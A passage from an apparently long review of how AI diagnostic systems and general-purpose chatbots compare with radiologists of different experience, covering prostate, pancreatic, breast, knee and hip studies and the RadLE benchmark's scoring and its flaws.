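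| 3 | 90% | 87% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% |
| 7 | 97% | 90% |

In the second column, a system with 92% accuracy performs as well as a panel of between three and five readers. In the third column, no panel can match it, because accuracy never exceeds 90% however many readers are added. Sampling real answers, as Resnick and colleagues do, accounts for mistakes that readers share, which extrapolating from their average accuracy would miss.

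Rater equivalence suits breast screening especially well because many programmes already use two readers, so the practical question is whether a system is equivalent to more than one. It is less useful for comparing a system with radiologists of different seniority, because a system equivalent to three residents may still perform worse than one subspecialist. Researchers would need a separate curve for each group to make that comparison.

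### One position or a profile

The case for a single position is partly practical, because a hospital deciding whether to buy a system, or how closely to supervise it, wants an overall answer. People's abilities are uneven too, and hospitals still find it useful to know that someone is a third-year resident. The ranking is also sometimes the same across body parts. Datta and colleagues found that specialists were more accurate than trainees, and trainees more accurate than every model, in each part of the body they tested. But some of those areas had only eight or nine cases, too few to reveal any but the largest exceptions.

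The argument against describing an AI tool by its rank among radiologists is that a resident's weaknesses are easier to predict. A supervisor knows roughly what a third-year resident has practised and which mistakes to expect. In the mock examinations, the AI tool missed two foot fractures that all 26 radiologists detected, and it detected a wrist fracture that all 26 missed. It was wrong on 14 of the 148 X-rays that more than 90% of the radiologists got right, and right on 10 of the 20 that most of them got wrong. Ten of the 14 errors were on X-rays of bones and joints. A supervisor who knew only that the tool ranked 26th of 27 would not know to watch for any of this.

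An invented example shows how an average can describe none of the parts.

| Finding | Cases | Trainees | AI system | Specialists | Fraction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 100 | 75% | 95% | 90% | 1.33 |
| Fracture | 100 | 70% | 72% | 88% | 0.11 |
| Bone tumour | 20 | 40% | 10% | 75% | −0.86 |
| All | 220 | 70% | 77% | 88% | 0.40 |

The system is better than specialists at detecting a collapsed lung, about as good as trainees with fractures, and dangerous with bone tumours, though overall it seems to be as good as a good trainee. A hospital could sensibly use it to move patients with a possible collapsed lung up the queue, but a policy written for "a good trainee" would give it too little responsibility for collapsed lungs and too much for tumours. A single position on the human scale is therefore a reasonable summary when the system ranks about the same on each condition,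 and someone has to check the results for each condition to know that.

Reporting results separately for each finding makes them less precise, because each is based on fewer cases. With 20 bone tumours, a reader who is right half the time has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. A table with 30 findings will also contain some alarming results by chance. Researchers can reduce these problems by choosing the findings in advance and giving the number of cases and a confidence interval for each.

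Reporting accuracy by case difficulty requires no list of findings. Researchers group the cases by the share of human readers who got them right and give the system's accuracy in each group. Using the same readers to identify the hard cases and to compare with the system biases the comparison against the readers. On the 20 X-rays that most radiologists got wrong, the radiologists averaged 28% and the AI tool 50%, but some of that gap exists because the X-rays were selected for the radiologists' mistakes. Using half of the readers to sort the cases and the other half for the comparison removes this bias. This requires more readers than most studies have, although the PERFORMS records would have enough.

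## Results for AI systems built for one diagnostic task

In the largest reader studies of prostate and pancreatic cancer, single-task AI systems outscore the average radiologist. Their lead mostly disappears when radiologists work as they normally do, with access to the patient's history and to colleagues. On other tasks, the systems perform like a trainee or clearly worse than a radiologist. CheXNet's comparison used four radiologists and VersaMammo's used six, but two recent cancer studies each recruited more than 60, which makes their estimates of the average radiologist's performance much more reliable.

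### Prostate cancer on MRI

The PI-CAI study, published in The Lancet Oncology in 2024, compared an AI system with 62 radiologists from 20 countries who had a median of seven years' experience reading prostate MRI. The test set had 400 scans, 133 of them from men with clinically significant cancer, meaning a grade of at least intermediate risk. The reference standard combined tissue samples with at least three years of follow-up. Each radiologist read about 100 scans and rated each man's risk from 0 to 100. Both the radiologists and the system had the man's age, prostate volume and level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate disease.

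Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Biparametric Versus Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, split the same radiologists by expertise. Experts had read more than 1,000 prostate scans in total and more than 200 a year.

| Reader | AUC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| AI system | 0.91 (0.87–0.94) |
| 46 experts | 0.87 (0.84–0.90) |
| 16 non-experts | 0.83 (0.79–0.87) |

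The system's lead over the experts is about as large as the experts' lead over the non-experts, so its fraction of the gap is about 2.1. Under test conditions, the system ranks above the average expert. The study can't show where it would rank against trainees, because all 62 radiologists already reported prostate MRI in their clinical work.

Radiologists score prostate MRI from 1 to 5 on the PI-RADS scale, and a score of 3 or more usually leads to a biopsy. At that cut-off, the 62 readers averaged 89.4% sensitivity and 57.7% specificity. At the same sensitivity, the system produced half as many false positives, about 56 instead of 113 among the 267 men without significant cancer. This comparison probably overstates the system's advantage because it relies on averaged operating points. The AUCs avoid that problem because the researchers calculated them from each reader's risk ratings.

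The researchers also compared the system with the original hospital readings of all 1,000 test scans. Those radiologists could consult the patient's history and their colleagues, and they reached 96.1% sensitivity and 69.0% specificity. At the same sensitivity, the system's specificity was 68.9%. The researchers reported that they had not confirmed non-inferiority, although the lower limit of the interval for the difference, −0.04, was inside their margin of −0.05. The system had clearly outperformed radiologists in a test, but it only matched them in practice. The comparison may favour the hospital readings, because doctors used them in deciding which men should have a biopsy. Cancers that the radiologists missed were therefore less likely to be found, though follow-up would have revealed some.

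The system also performed unevenly across the 400 scans, which an average does not show. *Evaluating an AI-driven Triaging Workflow for MRI-based Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2026) simulated a workflow in which the system diagnosed 195 of the 400 examinations itself. On those, its sensitivity and specificity were both 94.7%.

### The prostate system in three new groups of men

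A follow-up study, SCARLET-1, appeared in *Radiology* in October 2026. It tested a newer version of the PI-CAI system, trained on twice as many scans, on men from three clinical trials that had supplied no training data. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports the results. The last column comes from the study's protocol in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025).

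| Trial | Men tested | AI system's AUC | Men with no biopsy or follow-up result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME (suspected cancer, 11 countries) | 476 | 0.86 | About 33% |
| STHLM3-MRI (screening, Sweden) | 1,108 | 0.89 | 67% |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM (screening, United Kingdom) | 390 | 0.84 | 59% |

These AUCs are slightly lower than the 0.91 in PI-CAI, which could be due to the change of hospital or to changes in the system. The newer version is a single model that takes 4 to 7 minutes per scan, while the original combined five algorithms and took about 30 minutes.

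Because so many men had no biopsy, the main test was of interchangeability, meaning whether the system agrees with the diagnosis the men received in practice at least as often as a randomly chosen radiologist would. For men without a tissue result, that diagnosis was the consensus of at least two expert radiologists. The system agreed with the diagnosis 83% of the time in PRIME and 87.7% in PROSTAGRAM, compared with 67.4% and 72.8% for radiologists.

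The 15-point lead is less decisive than it looks because, under the protocol, the researchers did not measure the radiologists' figures on these scans. They estimated them from the 62 PI-CAI readers, adjusting for how common cancer was. Those readers worked alone under test conditions, and PI-CAI's results show that hospital readings can be much better. Saha and colleagues warn in the protocol that interchangeability does not show that the system is as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the scans. In the published study, they describe the system as comparable to routine readings, which is a fairer description than a 15-point lead.

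At a strict threshold, the system also had opposite effects on unnecessary biopsies in the two screening trials. In the Swedish trial, it more than doubled them while finding about 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists. In the British trial, it cut them by more than 19% while finding a similar number of cancers. A screening programme could not have predicted from one trial whether the system would be more or less cautious than its own radiologists.

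### Pancreatic cancer on CT

PANORAMA is the counterpart of PI-CAI for the most common form of pancreatic cancer. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2025) compared an AI system with 68 radiologists from 40 centres in 12 countries, who had a median of nine years' experience. The comparison used contrast-enhanced CT scans from 391 patients, 144 of whom had cancer. Tissue samples and at least three years of follow-up established which patients had cancer. The system's AUC was 0.92 (0.89–0.94) and the radiologists' was 0.88 (0.85–0.91). The system passed the planned test of non-inferiority, with a margin of 0.05, and then the test of superiority (P = 0.001).

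The system therefore beat the radiologists' average by 0.04, the same margin as between the PI-CAI system and prostate experts, even though three-quarters of the radiologists had at least six years' experience. But 37% of the patients had cancer, far more than in ordinary abdominal CT, which may have shifted the radiologists' threshold for calling a scan positive. OncoDaily's *Findings from the PANORAMA study* gives one of their operating points as 96.1% sensitivity and 44.2% specificity, a cut-off so low that more than half of the patients without cancer would count as positive.

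PANDA, an earlier system, was compared with more clearly defined groups of readers, but on a less natural task. In *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, 33 readers (pancreatic imaging specialists, general radiologists and residents) interpreted 291 CT scans taken without contrast, which doctors don't normally rely on to diagnose this cancer. Every reader's operating point for detecting lesions was below the system's ROC curve, so PANDA outperformed even the specialists on these scans. This is stronger evidence than beating the readers' average.

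The review *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* counts both studies among the more mature evidence in the field but notes that neither shows that using the system leads to earlier diagnosis or longer survival.

### Breast tomosynthesis and the trouble with pooled groups

*Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 studies of AI for tomosynthesis, in which biopsies confirmed the cancers. It counted radiologists with under five years' experience as juniors. The positive predictive value in the last column is the share of positive calls that are cancer.

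| Reader | Data sets | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems alone | 8 | 12,555 | 88% | 74% | 41% |
| Junior radiologists | 2 | 310 | 76% | 94% | 87% |
| Senior radiologists | 4 | 961 | 86% | 93% | 90% |

The AI systems were significantly more sensitive than the juniors (P = 0.03) and did not differ significantly from the seniors in sensitivity, specificity or AUC. However, the positive predictive values suggest the reverse of a ranking with AI above juniors and level with seniors.

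Much of the difference in positive predictive value comes from the share of patients who had cancer. In the two studies with juniors, 57% and 70% of the cases were positive. In the studies of AI systems, the detection rate and sensitivity imply that only about 16% of the women had cancer. The next table applies the pooled sensitivities and specificities to the same share of cancers.

| Women with cancer | AI systems' positive predictive value | Juniors' positive predictive value |
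|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, similar to screening | 2% | 6% |
| 16% | 39% | 71% |
| 60% | 84% | 95% |

When 60% of cases are cancers, the gap in positive predictive value shrinks from 46 points to 11. The remaining gap comes from the juniors' higher specificity, which is very uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 48% to 100%, and at 48% the juniors' positive predictive value would be lower than the AI systems'.

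The sensitivities are also hard to compare because the AI systems called many more healthy women positive. Their extra sensitivity may come only from a lower threshold, as with Readers A and B. Under the equal-width bell-curve model, the pooled operating points imply an AUC of 0.90 for the AI systems and 0.95 for the juniors, which would reverse the ranking. That conversion is rough, since it gives 0.96 for the seniors, whose pooled AUC was 0.90.

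The AI systems and the juniors also read mostly different cases. Only one of the two studies with juniors also tested an AI system alone, so most of the AI result comes from other patients, hospitals and equipment. Unlike a paired comparison, a comparison of pooled subgroups does not cancel out differences in how difficult the scans were. Lyu and colleagues add that they used only the best model when a study tested several on overlapping patients, which tends to make AI look better. They also note that one system's developers deliberately accepted lower specificity so that it could rule out normal scans.

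The comparison with all radiologists draws on more data and gave AUCs of 0.89 for AI and 0.88 for radiologists. A 2023 meta-analysis with about a third as many studies had found 0.90 for AI and 0.79 for radiologists, so AI's apparent lead has nearly disappeared as evidence has accumulated. AI assistance did not significantly improve radiologists' results at any level of experience. AI may be more sensitive than junior radiologists, but a sample of 310 patients is too small to show that it reads tomosynthesis better than they do.

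### Knee MRI, between first-year and final-year residents

*Comprehensive deep learning-assisted multi-condition analysis of knee MRI studies* (Vuskov, Hermans and colleagues, 2025) is a much smaller study, but its groups are unusually clearly defined. Two residents were in their first year and had never read a knee MRI, and two were in their final year and had read at least 70 under supervision. All four read 50 scans, looking for conditions such as torn ligaments and damaged cartilage. Two specialists in bone and joint imaging agreed on the correct answers.

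After a four-week break, the residents read the scans again using a form prefilled with the model's answers, which they could change.

| Reader | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79% | 68% | 79% |
| First-year residents, alone | 72% | 53% | 78% |
| First-year residents, with the model | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Final-year residents, alone | 82% | 72% | 84% |
| Final-year residents, with the model | 82% | 78% | 81% |

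The model's accuracy is 70% of the way from that of the first-year residents to that of the final-year residents. On the conditions for which its AUC was at least 0.75, the model's accuracy is 86%, compared with 76% for first-year and 87% for final-year residents, which puts it 91% of the way. The 91% is somewhat too favourable, because the researchers identified those conditions from a larger set of scans that included the 50 in the test.

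With the model's help, first-year residents became more accurate, mainly because they missed less, though their specificity fell somewhat. They were still less accurate than the model alone. Final-year residents also became more sensitive and less specific, but their accuracy did not change. They read 10% faster, while first-year residents saved almost no time.

The form showed a red mark beside conditions on which the model was unreliable. When residents disagreed with the model on those conditions, first-years still switched to its answer 78% of the time and final-years 52% of the time. Only about half of these switches were correct, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. On the model's best conditions, first-year residents switched 85% of the time and were right in 71% of those cases. They gained most on these conditions but were poor at rejecting the model's bad advice on the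 unreliable ones.

Agreement between the two first-year residents rose from a kappa of 0.17 to 0.53, although starting from the same completed form would make any two readers agree more. Some of the switches may also have been ordinary changes of mind between sessions. Everyone read without the model first, so they also had more practice by the second session. With two people in each group, the study is only weak evidence about residents in general.

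### Fractures that X-rays barely show

OccuNet is designed to detect fractures of the femoral neck, the part of the thigh bone just below the hip joint. According to AuntMinnie's *AI model on par with experts in finding femoral-neck fractures*, a study published in September 2026 included 2,576 patients with suspected hip injuries at four hospitals. All had a CT or MRI scan during the same episode as their X-ray. These scans served as the reference standard, which could therefore include fractures that no reader had seen on the X-ray.

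| Reader | Sensitivity, all fractures | Sensitivity, fractures unclear or invisible on the first X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| OccuNet | 97.5% | 94.7% |
| Radiologists | 93.7% | 86.2% |
| Radiologists with OccuNet | 97.2% | – |
| Emergency doctors | 84.3% | 68.8% |
| Emergency doctors with OccuNet | 95.6% | – |

OccuNet's specificity was 98.8%, so its sensitivity did not come from calling nearly everything a fracture. On the 189 unclear fractures, it found about 16 more than the average radiologist and 49 more than the average emergency doctor, but this comparison favours the AI system because people find these cases hard. Its lead of about four points over radiologists on all fractures is a better measure of how it compares with them.

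The emergency doctors' results matter most for deciding where to use OccuNet, since these doctors are often the first to see the X-ray. With its help, they detected slightly more fractures than radiologists did without it. However, all the patients' cases were suspicious enough to need CT or MRI, and OccuNet's false-alarm rate could differ among the many people whose doctors consider an X-ray sufficient.

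### A breast MRI model that did worse than radiologists

Hall (2026), in *Study Reveals Mixed Results with Deep Learning Model for Breast MRI*, reports that an AI model performed clearly worse than radiologists' routine assessments. Researchers in Austria and elsewhere trained the model on 12,241 breast MRI examinations and tested it on 158 women from outside the training data, 21 of whom had cancer.

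| | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.767 | 90.5% | 54.7% |
| Radiologists | 0.913 | 95.2% | 77.4% |

The model missed cancer in two women and the radiologists missed it in one, a difference too small to interpret. The model also raised false alarms for 62 of the 137 women without cancer, twice as many as the radiologists.

In internal testing, the model had an AUC of 0.913 for separating low from high BI-RADS categories, as assigned by radiologists. The model had learned to predict these categories, and a model can do that fairly well but still be poor at detecting cancer. Its lower score on the outside test therefore reflects a change in both the hospital and the task. Brader and colleagues suggest that the model might eventually help to identify low-risk scans, but they have not shown that this would save any work.

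### Positions at new hospitals and on poor scans

An AI system often scores lower at a new hospital, but its rank among human readers falls only if those readers don't also find the scans harder. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection*, tested a system called ProAI on patients from five Chinese hospitals that had supplied no training scans, and on a public archive. They compared its results with radiologists' PI-RADS scores for the same patients.

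| Test set | Men | ProAI's AUC | Radiologists' AUC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 246 | 0.93 | 0.91 | +0.02 |
| Hospital 2 | 156 | 0.86 | 0.90 | −0.04 |
| Hospital 3 | 41 | 0.90 | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Hospital 4 | 51 | 0.92 | 0.93 | −0.01 |
| Hospital 5 | 345 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Public archive | 260 | 0.83 | 0.85 | −0.02 |

ProAI's AUC varied by 0.13 between test sets, but the AUC gap between it and the radiologists varied by only 0.06, and chance could explain the gap on every test set. Its sensitivity and specificity can't be compared across test sets in the same way, because the researchers chose a new threshold for each set after seeing the answers.

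*Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* compared licensed software with routine readings for 959 men, 86.5% of whom had significant cancer on biopsy. The AUCs, 0.763 and 0.739, did not differ significantly, but both were far below those in PI-CAI. At the usual cut-off, the software missed about 39 more cancers than the radiologists but raised about 21 fewer false alarms.

A system can also be called non-inferior when its measured accuracy is lower than the radiologists'. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* tested commercial software on 252 patients at six British sites and compared it with the original radiologists, who had the support of a multidisciplinary team. The software's AUC was 0.91 and the radiologists' was 0.95. The study describes the software as non-inferior, using a margin of 10 percentage points, twice the margin in PI-CAI and PANORAMA.

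The type of patient can affect a system's accuracy more than the hospital does. *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance* (Hall, 2026), a Stanford-led study, tested commercial software on 600 men. The software's AUC was 0.83 for men who had never had a biopsy, 0.82 for those with an earlier negative biopsy, and 0.71 for those under active surveillance, whose known cancer doctors monitor instead of treating. At the PI-RADS cut-off, its specificity in the surveillance group was 32%, and across all 600 men it was less specific than radiologists reading without it. PI-CAI excluded men already diagnosed with significant cancer, so its ranking provides little evidence of how a system would perform in follow-up clinics.

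A single-task system's accuracy can also fall more for some findings than for others at a new hospital. Vuskov and colleagues' knee model had a median AUC of 0.85 at the private practice that supplied its training scans and 0.78 at a university hospital. Its AUC stayed at 0.89 for anterior cruciate ligament tears but fell from 0.85 to 0.74 for cartilage damage on the shin bone.

Poor image quality may lower an AI system's accuracy more than it lowers radiologists'. Wu and colleagues found that both ProAI and the radiologists did worse on low-resolution scans, but that ProAI's performance fell more in some comparisons. PI-CAI excluded scans with severe distortion from movement, gas or metal implants, though it kept such exclusions to a minimum. OccuNet's developers prepared their system for poor X-rays by training it on images with simulated blur, shadows and overexposure. Such training is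 useful, but it can't replace testing on the faulty images that hospitals actually produce.

A hospital can compare a system with its own radiologists by running it on past scans they have read. This takes many cases. At the Chinese hospital with 41 men, the confidence interval for ProAI's AUC ran from 0.79 to 1.00, wide enough to include nearly every score in this section.

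## Results for general-purpose AI models

The best-known comparison of general-purpose models with radiology trainees included only four trainees, four specialists and 50 scans. It comes from Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), which the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India has run since September 2025. At first, every model scored below the trainees. Two months later a newer model scored above them, although the published figures disagree about how well the trainees did. In mid-2026, on a larger set of cases, the leading models gave nearly as many correct diagnoses as radiologists but lost points for wrong answers given with high confidence. Other studies have given models the examinations that radiologists take, but it is hard to tell from a pass how a model compares with radiologists at different levels of experience.

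### The first version of RadLE

Suvrankar Datta, the radiologist who leads the lab, told ReachMD, a broadcaster for doctors, that the project began after a patient at the launch of a well-known AI model described using the chatbot to choose between two treatments. Patients already photograph their scans and ask chatbots for a diagnosis, and Datta wanted to know how often the answers are right. Each case in the first version is therefore a single image without clinical history, which makes the test harder for people as well.

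The 50 cases are X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans that the team chose for their difficulty and keeps private. Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five models (GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.1) each named the disease. The researchers used the models through their ordinary websites, as a patient would. Experts marked the answers without knowing who gave them, with 1 point for the right diagnosis, 0.5 for a close one and 0 for a wrong one.

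The radiologists averaged 83%, the trainees 45% and GPT-5, the best model, 30%. Because near misses earned half a point, a score of 50% could mean 25 correct diagnoses, or 15 correct and 20 near misses. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that judging near misses was somewhat subjective.

Giving GPT-5 more time to reason barely changed its accuracy. Through the API, it scored 25% at low and medium reasoning effort and 26% at high effort, although the average time per case rose from about 10 seconds to 66. This suggests that GPT-5 was failing to detect the abnormality, which longer reasoning can't easily correct.

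The researchers also ran each model three times and measured how well its marks agreed between runs. The average kappa was 0.64 for GPT-5, 0.61 for o3, 0.53 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.41 for Grok-4 and about zero for Claude Opus 4.1. Kappa can also be close to zero when a model gets nearly every case wrong each time, so Claude Opus 4.1's kappa alone is weak evidence that its answers were erratic.

Datta and colleagues sorted the models' mistakes by reading the reasoning the models wrote before answering. In some cases, GPT-5 misread the image. It missed an obvious swelling at the lower end of a ureter, the tube from the kidney to the bladder, and described cysts in two normal kidneys. In other cases, it described the image correctly but drew the wrong conclusion, as when it noted over-inflated lungs and a narrow heart on a chest X-ray and then called the X-ray normal. It also tended to diagnose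 common acute conditions, such as pneumonia, when the patient had a rare disorder of the lung's blood vessels. The researchers suggest that common diseases appear more often in the models' training data, but they present this as an observed tendency, not an established cause.

A trainee would also find the rare diseases hard, but one who had noticed over-inflated lungs would be unlikely to report the X-ray as normal.

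### Gemini 3 Pro and the trainees

*Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, November 2025) reports results for Google's new model on the same 50 cases, with the same prompt and marking scheme.

| Reader | Points out of 50 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists, average | 41.5 | 83% |
| Trainees, average | 22.5 | 45% |
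| GPT-5, website | 15 | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, website, one run | 25.5 | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, API, run 1 | 29.5 | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, API, run 2 | 26 | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, API, run 3 | 30 | 60% |

The three API runs average 57%, about a third of the way from the trainees' score to the specialists', if the trainees' 45% is taken at face value. The improvement over GPT-5 on the website is 21 points, which is large and hard to explain by chance.

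The researchers illustrate the improvement with a case of acute appendicitis. GPT-5's reasoning had moved between two kinds of folded bowel, then to Crohn's disease, and its final answer was a folded small bowel. Gemini 3 Pro located the appendix, described its swollen wall and the inflamed fat around it, ruled out five similar conditions and gave the right answer. The model used details in the image here, but one case can't show how often it reasons this well.

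The model's lead over the trainees is much less certain than its lead over GPT-5. On the website, it beat the trainees by three points out of 50, but its scores in the API runs varied by up to four points under identical settings. A single run could therefore easily have put the model level with the trainees. Datta and colleagues nonetheless regard the API average as confirmation of the website result and evidence that the model's performance is stable.

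The choice of cases adds more uncertainty. For a reader who gets about half of 50 cases right, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, or slightly less if half points are given. Some of this uncertainty cancels out because the trainees read the same cases, but the comparison also depends on which four trainees took part.

The trainees ranged from first-year residents upward, but the results give only their average score. If the four had scored 25%, 40%, 50% and 65%, the average would be 45%, and a model with 51% would beat three of them but trail the most senior by 14 points. If all four had scored 45%, the same model would beat every trainee. "Surpasses trainees" describes both cases, and a hospital deciding how closely to supervise the model would want to know which one applies.

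### Three inconsistent figures

Version 1 of the paper also reports inconsistent scores for the trainees. It gives their overall score as 45%, but its table of results by type of scan gives them 57%, 58% and 53% on the three types. If the table is correct, their overall score must be between 53% and 58%, however many cases there were of each type.

The difference matters because of where Gemini 3 Pro falls.

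| Trainees' true score | Gemini 3 Pro, website (51%) | Gemini 3 Pro, API (57%) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 6 points ahead | 12 points ahead |
| 53%, the lowest possible from the table | 2 points behind | 4 points ahead |
| 56%, the plain average | 5 points behind | 1 point ahead |
| 58%, the highest possible from the table | 7 points behind | 1 point behind |

If the table by type of scan is right, the website result does not surpass the trainees' score, and the API result is about level with it. If the trainees' 45% is right, the reported conclusion holds. The November update repeats the 45% as 22.5 points out of 50, but the researchers may have copied it from the earlier paper. The four trainees' individual scores would show which figure is right. GPT-5 scored below the trainees either way, since its 30% is lower than all these figures.

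The paper also reports an impossible result for its main significance test. Friedman's test ranks the groups on each case to test whether some groups tend to rank higher than others. Its statistic is largest when the groups rank in the same order on every case, and that maximum is n × (k − 1) for n cases and k groups. With 50 cases and seven groups (radiologists, trainees and five models), the maximum is 50 × 6 = 300, but the paper reports 336.

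The researchers may have calculated the statistic correctly but described it wrongly. If they ranked the 13 individual readers (eight people and five models) instead of the seven groups, the maximum would be 50 × 12 = 600, and 336 would be possible. The radiologists' 53-point lead over the best model does not depend on this test. The trainees' much smaller lead or deficit against Gemini 3 Pro needs a separate test that allows for variation between readers as well as cases.

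The paper also reports an adjusted p-value of 1.00 for every comparison between GPT-5's three effort settings and the human readers. That value would indicate no evidence of a difference, but the same sentence describes GPT-5 as substantially below both human groups. The researchers probably meant comparisons between the effort settings, where 1.00 would make sense because the settings differed by one percentage point.

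Datta's publication list, on Ashoka University's *Suvrankar Datta*, gives version 1 only as a 2025 preprint and lists no correction.

### RadLE 2.0 and "I don't know"

The lab released *Radiology's Last Exam 2.0* in July 2026 as a technical report and leaderboard. It has 200 cases, up from 50, and covers 16 models, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The main change is that readers may answer "I don't know" and must rate their confidence from 0 to 4 when they give a diagnosis.

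In the ReachMD interview, Datta said that a correct diagnosis adds its confidence rating to the score, from 0 for an admitted guess to 4 for certainty, and a wrong diagnosis subtracts it. "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum total is 2,000 points for 200 cases, or 10 per case, so a confidence rating of 4 must be worth 10 points. If the conversion is proportional, each step of confidence is worth 2.5.

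Three invented readers each review 200 cases. The always-certain reader gives every diagnosis a confidence of 4. The abstaining reader gives a confidence of 4 when sure and otherwise answers "I don't know". The hedging reader diagnoses every case but gives 100 of the diagnoses a confidence of only 1, and 20 of those 100 are right.

| Reader | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Raw accuracy | Score out of 2,000 |
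|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always certain | 110 | 90 | 0 | 55% | 200 |
| Abstaining | 100 | 30 | 70 | 50% | 700 |
| Hedging | 110 | 90 | 0 | 55% | 650 |

The always-certain reader scores 10 × (110 − 90) = 200. The abstaining reader has the lowest raw accuracy but the highest score. The hedging reader is right and wrong as often as the always-certain reader, but loses 2.5 points instead of 10 for most mistakes.

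The radiologists in RadLE 2.0 scored 988.7, and the best model scored 758. The Decoder reports that the ranking of the models depends on which of three indices the researchers use.

| Index | What it measures | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy index | Diagnoses that are right | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Confidence-weighted index (the main one) | Right and wrong answers, weighted by confidence | Claude Fable 5 |
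| Handover readiness index | Recognising which cases to pass to a radiologist | Muse Spark 1.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as accurate as the radiologists, but every model scored below them on the main index. Many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and many medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The researchers found that several models would have scored much better if they had answered less often.

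The best model scored 231 points below the radiologists, a gap equivalent to about 23 mistakes made with full confidence. If it had answered "I don't know" on those 23 cases and kept all its correct answers, it would have roughly matched the radiologists' score without any more correct diagnoses. In practice, a model can't withhold only its wrong answers, because some of the answers it is unsure about are right.

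The choice of cases still makes the scores considerably uncertain. A model with 110 right answers, 34 wrong ones and 56 abstentions, all at full confidence, would score 760, close to the best model's total, with a standard error of about 107 points. A gap of 231 points is about twice that, so it is probably real, but a gap of 50 or 100 points between two models on the leaderboard could easily reverse on another 200 cases.

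### Why Gemini 3 Pro moved closer to the radiologists

Gemini 3 Pro was 26 to 32 points less accurate than the radiologists on the 50 cases of version 1, and nearly level with them on the 200 cases of version 2.0. This change doesn't measure how much AI has improved, because the model has the same name in both comparisons, while the cases, human readers and rules all changed.

The new rules allow abstention, which alone could narrow the gap in raw accuracy. A radiologist who answers "I don't know" gets no credit for that case, although a forced guess would sometimes have been right. If a radiologist is sure of 110 diagnoses out of 200, gets 100 of them right and abstains on the other 90, raw accuracy is 50%. If the rules forced a guess on each of the 90 and a third of the guesses were right, accuracy would be 65%. A model that answers nearly every case already gets credit for its lucky guesses.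 Raw accuracy therefore favours readers who guess more often, and comparing it between readers who abstain at different rates is misleading.

A fairer comparison would measure accuracy at the same coverage, the share of cases a reader answers. Researchers could rank a model's answers by confidence and compare the accuracy of its 110 most confident diagnoses with the radiologist's 91% on 110 cases. This resembles matching an AI system's specificity to a doctor's before comparing sensitivities.

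The Decoder describes the human comparison in version 2.0 as a panel of radiologists. The 758 points therefore show that the best model scored below specialists, but not how it compares with residents. Claude Fable 5 has since been superseded, and the lab plans to add new models as they appear.

### What the confidence score rewards

An ideal score would give readers the most points, on average, for stating their true confidence. The RadLE 2.0 score does not do this if each step of confidence is worth the same. A reader who has a probability p of being right and states a confidence c gains c with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p, so the average gain is

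c × p − c × (1 − p) = c × (2p − 1)

If p is above one half, the average gain grows with c, and the best choice is always 4. If p is below one half, the best choice is 0 or "I don't know". The ratings 1, 2 and 3 are never the best choice.

| Chance of being right | Average points if the reader claims 2 | Average points if the reader claims 3 | Average points if the reader claims 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
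| 40% | −1 | −1.5 | −2 |
| 60% | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 6.75 | 9 |

A radiologist who is 75% sure and honestly chooses 3 scores 3.75 on average, whereas a model that claims certainty on the same case averages 5. The score penalizes confident guesses that are more likely wrong than right, which is the problem the researchers set out to expose, but it also rewards overconfidence between 50% and 100%. If radiologists use the middle of the scale, as most people would, their score of 988.7 understates their performance, and the true gap between them and the models is larger.

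Proper scoring rules avoid this flaw. The simplest takes the reader's stated probability of being right and squares its difference from the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A reader who has a 75% chance of being right scores 0.19 on average by stating 75% and 0.25 by stating 100%, so stating the true probability gives the better score.

How heavily to penalize a mistake is a separate, medical choice. RadLE 2.0 takes off as many points for a confident wrong diagnosis as it gives for a confident right one, so answering raises the expected score only when the reader is more than 50% sure. If a wrong diagnosis lost five times as many points as a right one gained, the threshold would be 83%. A patient at home with no doctor to check the answer might want the stricter rule, while a radiologist using the model for suggestions might prefer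 a looser one, because a wrong suggestion wastes only a few seconds.

The handover index is meant to measure how useful a model is in practice. It combines how reliable the model's own answers are, how many cases it handles alone and how well it passes on the ones it would get wrong. These aims can conflict. A model that passes every case to a radiologist makes no mistakes but saves no work, and the more cases it handles alone, the more mistakes it can make.

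Models that are allowed to abstain may not do so sensibly. In experiments with written medical questions, adding "I don't know" to the answer options made models choose wrong answers more often. Models also abstained less often when the option was an admission of ignorance than when it was "none of the above".

### The British rapid-reading test

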